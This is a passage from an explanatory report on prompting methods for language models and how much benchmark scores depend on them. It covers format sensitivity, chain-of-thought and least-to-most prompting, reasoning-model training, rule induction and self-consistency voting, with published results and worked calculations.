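In one test, the model had to choose the next step in a set of WikiHow instructions from five options. A person first decided that a good next step makes progress and is feasible. The model then wrote a ten-point scale for each of these qualities, with a description of every point. The scales stayed in the conversation while the model rated each option, and code combined the ratings. GPT-4o chose correctly in 59.9% of cases, compared with 48.1% when it only rated each option from 1 to 10. Llama 3.2 improved from 20.4%, about what guessing would give, to 27.6%.

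To find out which part helped, Angel and Ferraro removed one at a time in another task, in which GPT-4o had to decide whether a summary still fitted a story after the story had changed. The measure here is macro F1, which gives the rarer of the two answers as much weight as the common one:

| Version | Mean score over five runs |
|---|---|
| Plain rating from 1 to 10 | 60.4 |
| Task split by a person, no scales | 59.9 |
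| Scale written by the model, no split | 62.6 |
| Both | 63.7 |

The split alone did not improve scores, so most of the improvement seems to come from the model's own wording. The differences are small, though, and the scores without the split varied widely between runs.

People still supplied much of the structure. In the WikiHow test, Angel and Ferraro chose the two qualities and tried four ways of combining the ratings. They apparently compared these on the same 66 questions used for the final scores, because the dataset has no separate part for tuning. In one of the printed prompts, they also warn the model not to assume that a step's requirements are already met. This warning addresses the hardest wrong options, which were steps that came too early.

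### Assumptions from older models

Before models like GPT-4, researchers often fine-tuned smaller models (trained them further on a single task) and built assumptions about the task into the model or its training. *FinePrompt* (Kim, Hong and colleagues, 2023) rewrote the assumptions behind six such models as prompts for GPT-4. One of the six, GenBERT, was trained on arithmetic before it learned to answer questions about numbers in a text. Its prompt version gives GPT-4 solved sums, such as 19517.4 − 17484 − 10071.75 + 1013.21 = −7025.14. Another, NumNet, had built-in information about which of two numbers is larger, and its prompt version states this in symbols, as in 14 < 57.

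Kim and colleagues tested these prompts on 256 questions from DROP, a reading test that requires arithmetic. The scores are the share of answers that exactly match the official text:

| Prompt for GPT-4 | No solved questions | Three solved questions |
|---|---|---|
| Plain | 46.4% | 73.2% |
| Comparisons of numbers (NumNet) | 61.8% | 75.1% |
| Solved sums (GenBERT) | 77.8% | 77.5% |

The sums added 31 points when the prompt had no solved questions, but only four when it had three. On a measure that gives credit for partly matching words, the gain without solved questions was only 17 points. Some of the 31 points therefore probably came from putting answers in the expected form, which the model can learn just as well from a few solved questions.

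The independence assumption works well for I-RAVEN but is false for questions that combine facts from several paragraphs. One such question is where the producer of the film *On Dangerous Ground* studied or worked. One paragraph names the producer and another names his college, so neither is enough by itself. Kim and colleagues wrote a prompt for such questions based on QUARK, a model that treated each paragraph of a source separately. The prompt lowered GPT-4's score for overlap with the correct answers from 62.4 to 40.2.

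Kim and colleagues acknowledge that writing such prompts requires a person to understand the older model's central assumption and put it into words.

### How much scores vary with format

All these gains are harder to interpret because trivial changes to a prompt can also have large effects on scores, especially in small or older models. *Prompt-agnostic Language Models* (2026) cites a 2024 finding that changing only details like spacing and capital letters, without changing the meaning, could shift scores by up to 76 points. *Understanding the Prompt Sensitivity* (2026) reports that the template around a question influences a model's raw token scores more than the question does.

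The effect depends on the task. In *What Single-Prompt Accuracy Misses*, Karmakar and Chatterjee (2026) moved the instruction away from the text it referred to. This lowered scores by 6 to 47 points when five small models classified short texts by topic or sentiment, but made little difference on two reasoning tests. They suggest that a single sentence without an instruction next to it could be something to classify or something to continue, while the purpose of a long question is clear. They did not test this explanation.

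Changes in wording affect larger models less, but still affect them. Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026), in *Brittlebench*, added typos, extra spaces, quotation marks and paraphrases to standard test questions. For each type of change, they used the version that lowered scores most. With changes to words and spacing, Claude Opus 4.5 lost 6.5 points on average over six tests and GPT-5 lost 9.3. Paraphrases lowered Claude's score by 0.4 points and GPT-5's by 5.7. Both models date from 2025, and GPT-5 ran with minimal reasoning. A single change altered the ranking of six open-weight models in 63% of cases.

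Romanou and colleagues also estimated how much of the variation in a model's results comes from the prompt. Let Y be 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, D the question and P the version of the prompt. Then

Var(Y) = Var_D(E_P[Y | D]) + E_D[Var_P(Y | D)]

The first term measures how much questions differ in difficulty, and the second measures how often the answer to the same question changes between versions. The second term made up about half of the total for most open-weight models and over 25% for Claude and GPT-5. These shares are upper limits, because each version ran only once and some answers might have changed even without a change of version.

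Such shares make the prompt's effect sound larger than it is. Suppose a model always gets seven out of ten questions right and one wrong, and gets the other two right in half the prompt versions. The total variance is 0.16, and the prompt accounts for 0.05 of it, or 31%, although it affects only two questions. The model's average score could even be the same in every version.

### Variation that comes from scoring

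Some of the reported sensitivity comes from the scoring method. Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Flaw or Artifact?*, gave seven models the same questions in 12 templates. They first scored the open-weight models on multiple-choice tests by the probability of each option, much as Hu and colleagues did with GPT-3. On ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions, the accuracy of Google's Gemma-2 ranged from 25% to 90% depending on the template. When they instead let the model write an answer and used another model to judge whether it meant the same as the correct one, the standard deviation between templates fell from 28 points to half a point.

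*Format Sensitivity Index* (Mehta, 2026) reports an extreme case in which Microsoft's Phi-4, when asked to answer in JSON, a strict data format, began 85% of its replies with a formatting mark that the prompt had forbidden. The scoring program could read only 2.8% of the replies, and Phi-4 scored 0.7%. Its average gap between the best and worst of five formats was 76 points, compared with 2.4 points for Qwen-2.5-72B, whose replies were almost always readable. Karmakar and Chatterjee found a similar fault in their own scoring program, which looked for the answer's letter at the start of the reply or of its last line. When they asked for reasoning first, accuracy on ARC-Challenge seemed to fall from at least 70% to less than 20%, but a different scoring rule largely removed the drop.

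Using a model as the judge adds another prompt, which may itself affect the scores. *JudgeSense* (2026) argues that researchers should measure this effect instead of assuming it is negligible. Hua and colleagues repeated one test with a second judge and got nearly the same scores, but that check did not vary the wording of the judge's instructions.

They also had people check a sample of the answers. All 12 templates led to the same verdict on 73% of the questions, but on only 52% of a set of very hard science questions. The models always chose the most probable token, so random sampling can't explain the remaining differences. Average scores can therefore be stable while many individual answers depend on the template. This fits the results of Romanou and colleagues, who found that typos lowered scores by several points even though the required answer format was unchanged.

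Misread replies could also have lowered the discriminative scores on Raven's matrices. Llama had to return a candidate's number, and the program might have misread a reply in any other form. Hersche and colleagues do not report how often this happened, so part of Llama's 56-point gain from predictive answering may come from replies that were easier for the program to read.

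## Step-by-step and decomposition prompts

The solved puzzles that Hersche and colleagues added to their Raven's prompts contained no working. Chain-of-thought prompting gets the model to write intermediate steps before its answer, either by showing it worked examples or by asking for steps in a sentence. The version without examples is called "zero-shot". Least-to-most prompting has the model split a problem into smaller problems and solve them in order. The techniques differ in how much a person writes:

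| Technique | A person writes | The model writes | Queries per question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chain of thought with examples | A few problems with worked solutions | Steps and answer for the new problem | 1 |
| Zero-shot chain of thought | One sentence asking for steps | Steps and answer | 2 in the original version |
| Least-to-most | Examples of splitting a problem and of solving the parts | A list of parts, then an answer to each | Usually 1 for the split and 1 for each part |

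### Worked examples

Wei, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models*, wrote out solutions to eight simple word problems and put them in front of each test question. In one of the eight, a server room has nine computers and gains five more on each of four days. The solution multiplies 5 by 4, adds 9 and ends with the answer, 29. The comparison prompt had the same kind of examples with answers only. These are the results on GSM8K, a test of 1,319 grade-school word problems:

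| Model (2022) | Examples with answers only | Examples with steps |
|---|---|---|
| PaLM, 8 billion parameters | 4.9% | 4.1% |
| LaMDA, 137 billion | 6.5% | 14.3% |
| GPT-3, 175 billion | 15.6% | 46.9% |
| PaLM, 540 billion | 17.9% | 56.9% |
| Codex | 19.7% | 63.1% |

Most models with fewer than 10 billion parameters did worse with steps. They wrote fluent but illogical ones.

In arithmetic, the examples seem to help mostly by getting the model to write steps, rather than by teaching it a method. Two other co-authors wrote solutions to the same eight problems, and LaMDA scored 15.5% and 17.6% with these, compared with 14.3% for the original set. With solutions that crowd workers had written for other problems, it scored about 12.6%, still nearly twice its score without steps.

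Other tasks depended much more on who wrote the prompt. In one, several people flip or don't flip a coin that starts heads up, and the model has to work out whether it is still heads up. Guessing would give 50%. LaMDA scored 99.6% with the original examples, which count the flips and check whether the number is odd or even, but 77.5% and 71.4% with the other two co-authors' versions. In a preliminary test on reversing a list of five items, two co-authors couldn't write a prompt that worked, and a third wrote one that solved the task perfectly. Someone who saw only the third co-author's score would credit the model with this ability without knowing how much it depended on the prompt.

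### One sentence instead of examples

Kojima, Gu and colleagues (2022), in *Large Language Models are Zero-Shot Reasoners*, left out the examples and added "Let's think step by step" after the question. The model wrote its steps in reply to a first prompt. A second prompt repeated everything and ended with words like "Therefore, the answer is", so that a program could find the answer. With a version of GPT-3 from 2022, the results were as follows:

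| Test | Without the sentence | With the sentence |
|---|---|---|
| MultiArith (word problems) | 17.7% | 78.7% |
| GSM8K | 10.4% | 40.7% |
| Last letters of four words | 0.2% | 57.6% |
| CommonsenseQA (everyday knowledge) | 68.8% | 64.6% |

Some of the other reported gains come from how the program read the model's answers. On StrategyQA, a set of yes-or-no questions, with one wording of the request for the final answer, adding the sentence raised accuracy from 12.7%, which is far below guessing, to 54.8%. When Kojima and colleagues changed that wording, the model scored 54.3% without steps and 52.3% with them.

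The sentence contains nothing about arithmetic or coins, so the model has to find the method itself. Kojima and colleagues use Chollet's terms to associate prompts written for one task with narrow generalization and their own sentence with broad generalization. The distinction seems fair, but the last-letter question is a poor example of it because asking the model to take the last letters of some words and join them already gives it the method.

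A person chose the sentence, though. Kojima and colleagues compared 16 phrases on MultiArith, the same test that gave their most impressive result. "Let's think" scored 57.5%, and "Don't think. Just feel." scored 18.8%, about the same as no phrase at all. The chosen sentence also helped on most of the other reasoning tests, so it isn't merely tuned to MultiArith.

Worked examples helped more than the sentence when they suited the task. Eight of them raised the GSM8K score to 48.7%. Examples from the wrong task helped much less than the sentence did. With worked solutions to CommonsenseQA questions in the prompt, the model solved 27.0% of MultiArith, not much more than the 17.7% it solved with neither the examples nor the sentence. So good examples contain some information that the sentence lacks, and writing them requires knowing what kind of question the model will be asked.

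Asking for steps did little to help models solve Raven's matrices. *Large Language Models Are Not Strong Abstract Reasoners* (2023) reports tests of GPT-4 and two weaker models on RAVEN puzzles in text form. Chain-of-thought prompts lowered all three models' scores when they chose from a list, and helped only GPT-3.5 when they had to write the answer. The paper's conclusion that prompt quality has little effect looks too strong, given GPT-4's 17-point gain from disentangled prompts on similar puzzles. Unlike a disentangled prompt, a general request for steps leaves the model to discover that the attributes are independent.

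### What written steps add

Today's large language models are mostly transformers, networks that pass each token through a fixed number of layers. Each layer processes all the tokens at once but needs the results of the layer below. A model that answers immediately therefore gets only as many consecutive steps of calculation as it has layers, however long the question is. Writing tokens before the answer allows more steps, because each token goes back into the first layer and the next pass can start from a finished result.

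Repeated squaring is a simple case. Starting with 3, squaring it, and keeping the remainder after division by 11 each time gives 3, 9, 4, 5, 3. Each number depends on the one before, and nobody knows a general shortcut for large numbers. A model that writes the numbers down does one squaring at a time, while a model that doesn't has to compute the whole sequence within its layers.

Li, Liu and colleagues (2024) proved a version of this idea in *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems*. A transformer with a fixed number of layers and fixed numerical precision can solve only a limited class of problems if it answers immediately. If it first writes T tokens, it can compute anything that a circuit of T logic gates can, as long as the size of its internal representation of each token grows slowly with the length of the input. They also trained small transformers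 on repeated squaring and two other tasks that probably have to be done in sequence. A few layers were enough when the networks wrote out steps, but without steps they needed far more layers or failed. *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth* (2026) uses the same reasoning to measure how much a task requires written steps.

The theorem is about what a transformer could compute with suitable weights. It doesn't explain every gain, because some of the tasks that improved most are not serial. The last letter of one word doesn't depend on the last letter of another. Telling whether the number of coin flips is odd or even also needs little depth, and Li and colleagues found that one layer was enough to learn it. LaMDA had far more layers but did no better than guessing on four flips until the prompt contained steps. Steps probably help on tasks like these because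 the model's training never produced a one-pass solution, while each small step is easy and the written text stores the results until the model needs them.

Wei and colleagues tried to separate extra computation from useful content. In one variant, LaMDA wrote a row of dots before its answer, as many as there were characters in the equation. In another, it answered first and gave its reasoning afterwards:

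| LaMDA, 137 billion parameters | GSM8K | Last letters of two words |
|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 6.5% | 5.8% |
| Dots, then answer | 6.4% | 7.2% |
| Answer, then steps | 6.1% | 0.0% |
| Steps, then answer | 14.3% | 77.5% |

The failure of the dots fits the serial account. Each dot is the same whatever the model has worked out, so it can't carry a result to the next stage. Steps written after the answer come too late to help produce it.

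Any useful intermediate text provides this general benefit, whoever thought of the steps. Li and colleagues point to two studies from 2022 in which worked examples with incorrect reasoning still raised scores. Hand-written examples can also convey a specific procedure, such as which quantities to write down and in what order. Unlike the general benefit, the procedure is a clear case of hidden inductive bias, and it distinguishes the two ways of joining last letters.

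### Last letters by two methods

For this task, Wei and colleagues wrote four examples, each with a two-word name, which raised PaLM's accuracy on other two-word names from 7.6% to about 99%. They call this a toy task, since "perfect solution structures are already provided" in the examples and the model only has to repeat the steps with new words. LaMDA followed the steps exactly for "Daniel Friedman" but still got the answer wrong, because it took the last letter of "Friedman" to be m.

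Zhou, Schärli and colleagues (2022), in *Least-to-Most Prompting Enables Complex Reasoning in Large Language Models*, used longer lists. Their chain-of-thought prompt contains two worked examples, one with a list of two words and one with the same list plus a third word. Their least-to-most prompt contains three examples. One shows how to split a list into progressively longer sublists that all start at the first word, and the other two show how to solve the parts.

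Suppose the list is "paper, garden, yellow, silent". With chain of thought, the model writes all its reasoning and the answer in reply to one query. With least-to-most, a first query returns four lists: "paper", "paper, garden", "paper, garden, yellow" and the full list. A program then sends one query for each list and includes the earlier answers in the prompt.

| Word reached | Chain of thought | Least-to-most |
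|---|---|---|
| paper | last letter r | r |
| garden | last letter n | r and n make rn |
| yellow | last letter w | rn and w make rnw |
| silent | last letter t; r, n, w and t make rnwt | rnw and t make rnwt |

Both methods find the same letters, but chain of thought joins them all at the end, which gets harder with every extra word. Least-to-most only adds one letter at a time to a string it has already built. Zhou and colleagues describe their two solution examples as a base case and a recursive step, the two parts of a recursive computer program, so the person writing the prompt is in effect writing a short program in English for the model to run.

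They tested 500 lists of each length with Codex:

| Words in the list | Answers only | Chain of thought | Least-to-most |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.0% | 84.2% | 94.0% |
| 8 | 0.0% | 50.2% | 83.0% |
| 12 | 0.0% | 31.8% | 74.0% |

More examples don't explain the advantage, since chain of thought reached only 38.4% on 12 words even with eight examples instead of two. The model always split the lists correctly and rarely got a last letter wrong. Most errors occurred when it joined the letters, which ordinary code does without error. For instance, when adding w to "dte", it wrote "dte" again. If errors at each word were independent, 74% accuracy over 12 words would mean about 97.5% accuracy per word, so even a small error rate per word adds up.

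The zeros in the first column exaggerate what the steps contribute. In this version, the question is only the list of words, without a statement of the task. A model given "think, machine" followed by "ke" has to infer the rule from two examples and apply it, whereas the worked solutions spell the rule out. In Wei and colleagues' version, the question does state the task, and PaLM still solved only 7.6% of the two-word names without steps. So inferring the rule and applying it are both difficult, but Zhou and colleagues' comparison doesn't separate the two difficulties.

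### Commands and actions

SCAN is a test in which a command such as "look thrice after jump" has to become a sequence of actions, here JUMP LOOK LOOK LOOK. In its hardest version, the test commands need longer sequences than any in the training data. Networks trained in the usual way did poorly on it, and several research groups had built special architectures for it. Zhou and colleagues compared three kinds of prompt:

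| Model (2022 or earlier) | Answers only | Chain of thought | Least-to-most |
|---|---|---|---|
| Codex (code-davinci-002) | 16.7% | 16.2% | 99.7% |
| GPT-3 (text-davinci-002) | 6.0% | 0.0% | 76.0% |
| Earlier Codex (code-davinci-001) | 0.4% | 0.0% | 60.7% |

The least-to-most method uses 22 hand-written exemplars. According to the abstract, it needs "just 14 exemplars", while specialized models train on more than 15,000. Those 14 show how to translate commands into actions, and the chain-of-thought prompt also contains them. The least-to-most method adds eight that show how to split a long command into short ones. Since both methods share the 14, the increase from 16.2% to 99.7% measures the effect of splitting the command first.

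The comparison with 15,000 training examples is less fair. A network trained on those examples has to discover SCAN's grammar, whereas Zhou and colleagues already knew it and chose their 14 examples to cover all of it. They also had the model write repetitions in a shorthand, such as "LOOK" * 2 for two looks, which a script then expanded. The model therefore never had to write out the long sequences that make the test hard. This was reasonable engineering, but it meant that people had already solved most of SCAN. The model had to apply the grammar to new commands, and the weaker models still got a quarter or more of them wrong. Even Codex made 13 errors on the whole test. In one, it had to repeat a fourfold repetition three times, and it wrote nine repetitions instead of 12.

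Decomposition helped much less on problems that no single grammar covers. In GSM8K, each word problem has to be split in its own way. Zhou and colleagues used a prompt with one example that first lists the sub-questions and then answers them. This prompt scored 62.4%, compared with 61.0% for the same example without the list. The gain was larger, from 39.1% to 45.2%, on problems that take at least five steps.

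### From the prompt into the weights

A practical drawback of worked examples is that a person has to write a new set for each kind of task, according to the survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026). The survey also notes that smaller and smaller models can use chains of thought, partly because developers now train models to produce them.

The Chinese company DeepSeek published a detailed account of such training in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025). It began with a base model that had learned only to continue text, and trained it by reinforcement learning, in which a program rewards good outputs and training makes them more likely. For each question in mathematics, coding or logic, the model wrote 16 answers. The program gave each answer i a reward rᵢ for a correct result and for keeping to a required format, and compared it with the rest of its group:

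Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean of the 16 rewards) / (standard deviation of the 16 rewards)

If four of the 16 answers are right and the reward is 1 or 0, each right answer gets about +1.7 and each wrong one about −0.6. Training then makes the tokens of the right answers more likely, including all the steps that led to them, even though the program never checked those steps.

The resulting model, R1-Zero, improved from 15.6% to 77.9% on AIME 2024, a difficult American mathematics competition. Voting over several answers raised its score to 86.7%. Its answers became longer during training, and it increasingly checked its work and tried other approaches. DeepSeek deliberately left out human-written solutions at this stage, arguing that imitating human reasoning caps a model's performance and prevents it from finding better methods that people don't use. In this report's terms, hand-written steps are an inductive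 bias that can limit the model.

People still contributed a good deal. DeepSeek used a fixed template with instructions to reason before answering, a longer form of Kojima and colleagues' idea. It also chose questions with checkable answers, and the base model's training text presumably included many worked solutions. R1-Zero's reasoning was hard to read and sometimes mixed English and Chinese, so DeepSeek first trained the released model, R1, on thousands of examples of reasoning in a conversational, human style.

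This training makes one part of the hidden-bias argument out of date. In 2022 it was fair to object that the habit of working step by step came from the prompt and that GPT-3 didn't show it by itself. A reasoning model has learned the habit and applies it to questions that no prompt writer has seen, so a score for the model rightly includes it. o3-mini's success on Raven's puzzles with entangled prompts is an example. But the argument still applies to specific procedures. If someone gives a reasoning model the grammar of SCAN or a separate query for each attribute, that knowledge comes from outside, however well the model reasons.

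### Whether the prompts still help

The gain from chain-of-thought prompting is the difference between a model's scores with and without it, but the baseline score has become hard to measure because models now write steps without being asked. Ariel, Hadad and colleagues (2026), in *Spontaneous reasoning reorders language models' gains from chain-of-thought*, tested 29 open-weight models of up to 35 billion parameters. On GSM8K questions, practically every answer was longer than 16 tokens when the prompt didn't mention working, and a third were still that long when it forbade working "under any circumstances". Not all long answers contained reasoning, but about two thirds of those to mathematics questions did in another run that asked only for the final answer.

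Ariel and colleagues therefore measured the direct answer in two ways. They either asked for the answer alone, or forced it by writing the opening of the model's reply themselves and stopping the model 16 tokens later. They then compared both with "Let's think step by step". The table shows the gains for Qwen4-Max, a commercial model whose built-in reasoning they had switched off:

| Test | Gain over a requested direct answer | Gain over a forced direct answer |
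|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 (competition mathematics) | 2.7 points | 16.0 points |
| BIG-Bench Hard (logic and language) | 8.0 points | 16.2 points |
| GSM8K | 1.4 points | 6.1 points |

The second column shows roughly how much this model gains from writing out steps, and the first shows how much it gains from being asked to. In mathematics, the steps still matter a lot, but asking for them makes little difference. The forced figures may be somewhat too high, because cutting a reply short can disturb a model in other ways. Three leading developers no longer let users switch off reasoning in their flagship models, which makes the comparison difficult for those models.

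The choice of baseline also changes which models appear to benefit. In about one in five pairs of models, the model that gained more with the first method gained less with the second.

In the same study, putting five GSM8K questions with bare answers in the prompt lowered accuracy by 5.7 points when the models were free to write and raised it by 2.9 points when they had to answer at once. The examples nearly stopped the models from reasoning, and the share of long answers fell from 44% to 4%. A similar effect might have contributed to GPT-4's losses with 16 solved Raven's puzzles, although that prompt already included an instruction to give only numbers.

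Worked solutions can do harm too. Pushkin, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Soft Guidance Starts to Outperform CoT Prompting as LLMs Improve*, gave three small models from 2024 up to 16 human-written solutions from GSM8K's training set. The first column shows each model's best result with any number of these:

| Model | Worked solutions | Question alone | "Let's think step by step" |
|---|---|---|---|
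| Mathstral 7B, trained for mathematics | 74.2% | 83.8% | 86.1% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 87.6% | 88.6% | 90.9% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 80.3% | 67.3% | 81.4% |

The old result still holds for Llama, the least specialized of the three models, and steps from either kind of prompt add 13 or 14 points. Mathstral loses almost ten points with the human solutions. Pushkin and colleagues think such examples distract a model that already has its own way of reasoning, because the model also has to copy their style and format. Their best evidence is that Mathstral scored up to 83.6% when the examples were its own solutions. The human solutions harm Qwen only slightly. The paper's text gives Qwen's best score with them as 83.4%, but the results table lists 87.6% for four examples.

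These models are small by current standards, and one arithmetic test can't settle the question for other models. Still, both studies suggest that training now provides the general part of what the 2022 prompts supplied, leaving prompt writers to add knowledge of the particular task.

### Inferring hidden rules

Written reasoning may help less with a Raven's matrix than with arithmetic, which has known methods, because the solver has to find the matrix's rule first. *Reasoning Can Hurt the Inductive Abilities of Large Language Models* (Jin, Luo and colleagues, 2025) tested this with transcripts of chess, poker, dice and blackjack games. Some of the rules were normal and the researchers had made up the others. In one made-up chess rule, for instance, a piece moved any distance in a straight line and then one square diagonally. The models saw only the play and had to state the rules.

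Most models got over 90% of the normal rules right. On one of the invented chess rules, non-reasoning models such as GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3 scored 55–65%, while the reasoning models scored below 25%. The other games had similar gaps.

The researchers read the failed reasoning and found that the most common error was using arithmetic where it didn't belong, such as treating card suits or chess pieces as numbers. This accounted for 40% to 61% of errors, depending on the game and model. Other models generalized from too few moves or invented rules that nothing in the transcript supported. Splitting the problem badly accounted for at most 14% of errors.

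Jin and colleagues also offer a theory of why more reasoning can hurt. They treat reasoning as a series of noisy corrections to a belief. If e is the distance from the truth, each step changes it as follows:

eₖ = (1 − γα) eₖ₋₁ − γεₖ

Here γ is how far a step moves the belief, α is how well the step's sub-question fits the problem, and ε is random error. A misleading sub-question has a negative α and makes the error grow. From this they derive an ideal number of steps, after which the expected error rises again. However, if γ and the average α stay the same throughout, the two main terms of their formula add up to

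c + (b − c) rᴺ

where N is the number of steps, b the initial squared error, r = (1 − γα)² and c the level at which noise and correction balance. With helpful sub-questions, r is less than 1, so this expression moves steadily from b towards c and never turns around. In that case the turning point has to come from a third term, which the researchers add for variation in the quality of the sub-questions. The theory therefore depends heavily on how that variation builds up.

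The experiment also has weaknesses. It compares different models, not the same model with and without reasoning. Two of the four reasoning models had only 32 billion parameters, and one of those was a small version of R1 compared with the full DeepSeek-V3. GPT-4o judged whether each stated rule was correct, including the rules it had stated itself. The result for OpenAI's o3 is harder to dismiss, since o3 was a leading model at the time and also did badly on the invented rules.

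The results also seem to conflict with o3-mini's success on Raven's matrices, which require the solver to infer rules too. The difference may arise because every attribute in the text version of a Raven's matrix is a number and the hardest rule is arithmetic. A tendency to calculate does no harm there and may well help, but it is a poor inductive bias for card suits.

Jin and colleagues then improved the reasoning models' scores with prompts. They told the models to identify the relevant objects, propose rules and check them against the play, added worked examples that avoid calculation, and limited the output to 1,000 tokens. Together these changes raised accuracy on the invented rules by 20% to 40% in chess and dice, and in most games the reasoning models then did better than the ordinary ones. But the researchers wrote these prompts after studying how models failed at the same four games.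 The warning against calculation, in particular, relies on knowledge of this test that a player new to the games would not have.

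## Self-consistency: voting over repeated answers

Step-by-step prompts aim to improve each reply. Self-consistency leaves the prompt alone, samples several replies to it and returns the most frequent answer. Hersche and colleagues did this on Raven's matrices when they took the majority of seven samples. Wang, Wei and colleagues (2022), in *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models*, introduced the method for chain-of-thought prompts, where each reply contains reasoning and then an answer:

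1. Send the same prompt n times at a temperature above zero, so that the replies can differ.
2. Extract the final answer from each reply and discard the reasoning.
3. Return the answer that occurs most often.

If aᵢ is the answer in reply i, the result is

argmax over a of Σᵢ 1(aᵢ = a)

The term 1(aᵢ = a) equals 1 if reply i gave the answer a and 0 otherwise, so the sum counts the votes for a, and "argmax" picks the answer with the most votes. This is usually called "majority voting", but "plurality voting" is more accurate because the winner doesn't need more than half of the votes.

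In one example from Wang and colleagues, Henry stops twice on a 60-mile bike ride, first after 20 miles and again 15 miles before the end. The task is to find the distance between the stops. Choosing the most probable token at each step, Google's PaLM subtracted 20 from 60 and answered 40. In two sampled replies, it reached 25, once by subtracting both distances from 60 and once by placing the second stop at mile 45. A vote over these three replies would return 25. Wang and colleagues hypothesize that correct lines of reasoning, even when they differ, lead to the same final answer more often than faulty ones do.

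### The 2022 results

Wang and colleagues compared a vote over 40 samples with a single reply made of the most probable tokens. Both used the same worked examples in the prompt:

| Test | Model | Single reply | Vote over 40 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | PaLM, 540 billion parameters | 56.5% | 74.4% |
| GSM8K | Codex | 60.1% | 78.0% |
| GSM8K | UL2, 20 billion | 4.1% | 7.3% |
| StrategyQA | PaLM | 75.3% | 81.6% |
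| CommonsenseQA | PaLM | 79.0% | 80.7% |
| Last letters of four words | LaMDA, 137 billion | 8.2% | 8.2% |

(The GSM8K baselines are up to three points lower than those in Wei and colleagues' paper, although the examples were the same.)

Voting also helped when the prompt contained no worked examples. With only "Let's think step by step" added to the question, voting raised PaLM's GSM8K score from 43.0% to 69.2%. PaLM scored 56.5% with a single reply and eight hand-written solutions in the prompt, so in this case voting more than made up for the lack of hand-written solutions.

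Weighting each vote by the probability that PaLM assigned to the reply made almost no difference (74.1%, compared with 74.4% for unweighted votes), because the probabilities were all about equal. How the replies were varied mattered more. When Wang and colleagues sampled 40 replies from LaMDA with one prompt, the vote scored 27.7% on GSM8K. It scored 19.2% when they instead put the worked examples in 40 different orders and took the most probable reply to each.

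### Seven votes

Voting needs short answers that a program can match. *A Survey on Self-Improving Test-Time Intelligence* (2026) warns that extra votes can mislead when it is unclear whether two answers are equivalent. Two essays are rarely identical, and even "0.5" and "1/2" count as different answers unless the program is written to treat them as equal. Voting also requires that errors be at least partly independent and that the correct answer be more common than any single wrong one.

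Suppose first that a question has only two possible answers and each sample is right with probability p. Seven votes give the right answer when at least four of them are right:

P(vote is right) = Σ C(7, k) pᵏ (1 − p)⁷⁻ᵏ, for k from 4 to 7

Here C(7, k) is the number of ways to choose which k of the seven samples are right. For p = 0.6, the four terms are 0.290, 0.261, 0.131 and 0.028, which add up to 0.71. More votes widen the gap between a model that is usually right and one that is usually wrong:

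| One sample | 7 votes | 21 votes | 101 votes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 71% | 83% | 98% |
| 40% | 29% | 17% | 2% |

With more than two possible answers, 40% can be enough. Suppose the other 60% is spread evenly over six wrong answers, 10% each. Three right votes out of seven now usually win, since the four wrong ones would have to pile up on one answer to prevent it. Counting all the cases, and breaking ties at random, the vote is right 67% of the time:

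| Distribution of single samples | 7 votes | Very many votes |
|---|---|---|
| 40% right, 60% on one wrong answer | 29% | 0% |
| 40% right, 10% on each of six wrong answers | 67% | 100% |

The accuracy of a single sample is the same in both rows, so it can't predict what voting will do. Li and Long (2026), in *Anytime-Valid PAC-Bayes Certificates for Adaptive Test-Time Scaling*, call voting a "mode amplifier", the mode being the most common answer. If the correct answer has probability p and the most common wrong answer has a smaller probability q, then with m possible answers and n votes

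P(vote is wrong) ≤ (m − 1) e⁻ⁿˢ, where s = −ln(1 − (√p − √q)²)

In the example with six wrong answers, p is 0.4, q is 0.1 and s is about 0.105, so a vote over 40 samples is wrong at most 9% of the time. If the most common answer is wrong, the chance that the vote is right has a similar bound and also shrinks exponentially with the number of samples.

The scattered case is common in practice. *When More Sampling Hurts* (Bay and Yearick, 2026) analysed 256 answers from a one-billion-parameter Llama model to each of the 500 problems in MATH-500. A single sample was right about 27% of the time, and the vote's accuracy levelled off at 45% after about 64 samples. The model was right in more than half of its samples on only 20% of the problems, so more than half of the vote's successes came from problems that the model usually got wrong, but with many different wrong answers. At least one sample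 was right on 88% of the problems, so the vote often missed a correct answer among the samples.

Samples from one prompt are statistically independent because each query uses fresh random choices, and Bay and Yearick found that the success rate on a given problem barely changed between five separate runs. But all the samples come from one model, so if it tends to misread a question, it will do so in most of them. The outcome of the vote depends on how the wrong answers to a single question are distributed.

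Voting can lower accuracy even when a model's average accuracy on two-answer questions is above 50%. Suppose a model is right 90% of the time on half of the questions and 30% of the time on the rest, for an average of 60%. Voting over many answers gets the first half right and the second half wrong, so the average falls to 50%.

### Worse on most questions, better on average

Bahuguna (2026), in *When Self-Consistency Backfires*, examined how voting affects accuracy on individual questions instead of on average. The study used GPQA Diamond, a set of 198 graduate-level questions in biology, chemistry and physics with four options each. Two small models, Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3-8B, answered each question 64 times at temperature 0.7, with a prompt that asked for reasoning before the answer. Voting "backfires" on a question if a vote over 64 samples has lower expected accuracy than one sample.

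| | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama-3-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Questions on which voting backfired | 56.6% | 65.7% |
| Average accuracy, one sample | 34.2% | 27.3% |
| Average accuracy, vote over 64 | 36.9% | 31.3% |
| Largest loss on one question | 47 points | 46 points |
| Largest gain on one question | 66 points | 70 points |

Both results can hold because the losses are smaller than the gains. For example, if a model answers three questions correctly in 20%, 20% and 45% of its samples, and the correct answer is the most common one only on the third, then with enough votes its accuracies become 0%, 0% and 100%. Accuracy falls on two of the three questions, but the average rises from 28% to 33%. Voting can lower accuracy on a question by less than 50 points, since it does so only when a wrong answer is more common than the right one. On a four-option question, it can raise accuracy by nearly 75 points if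 the right answer leads with just over a quarter of the samples.

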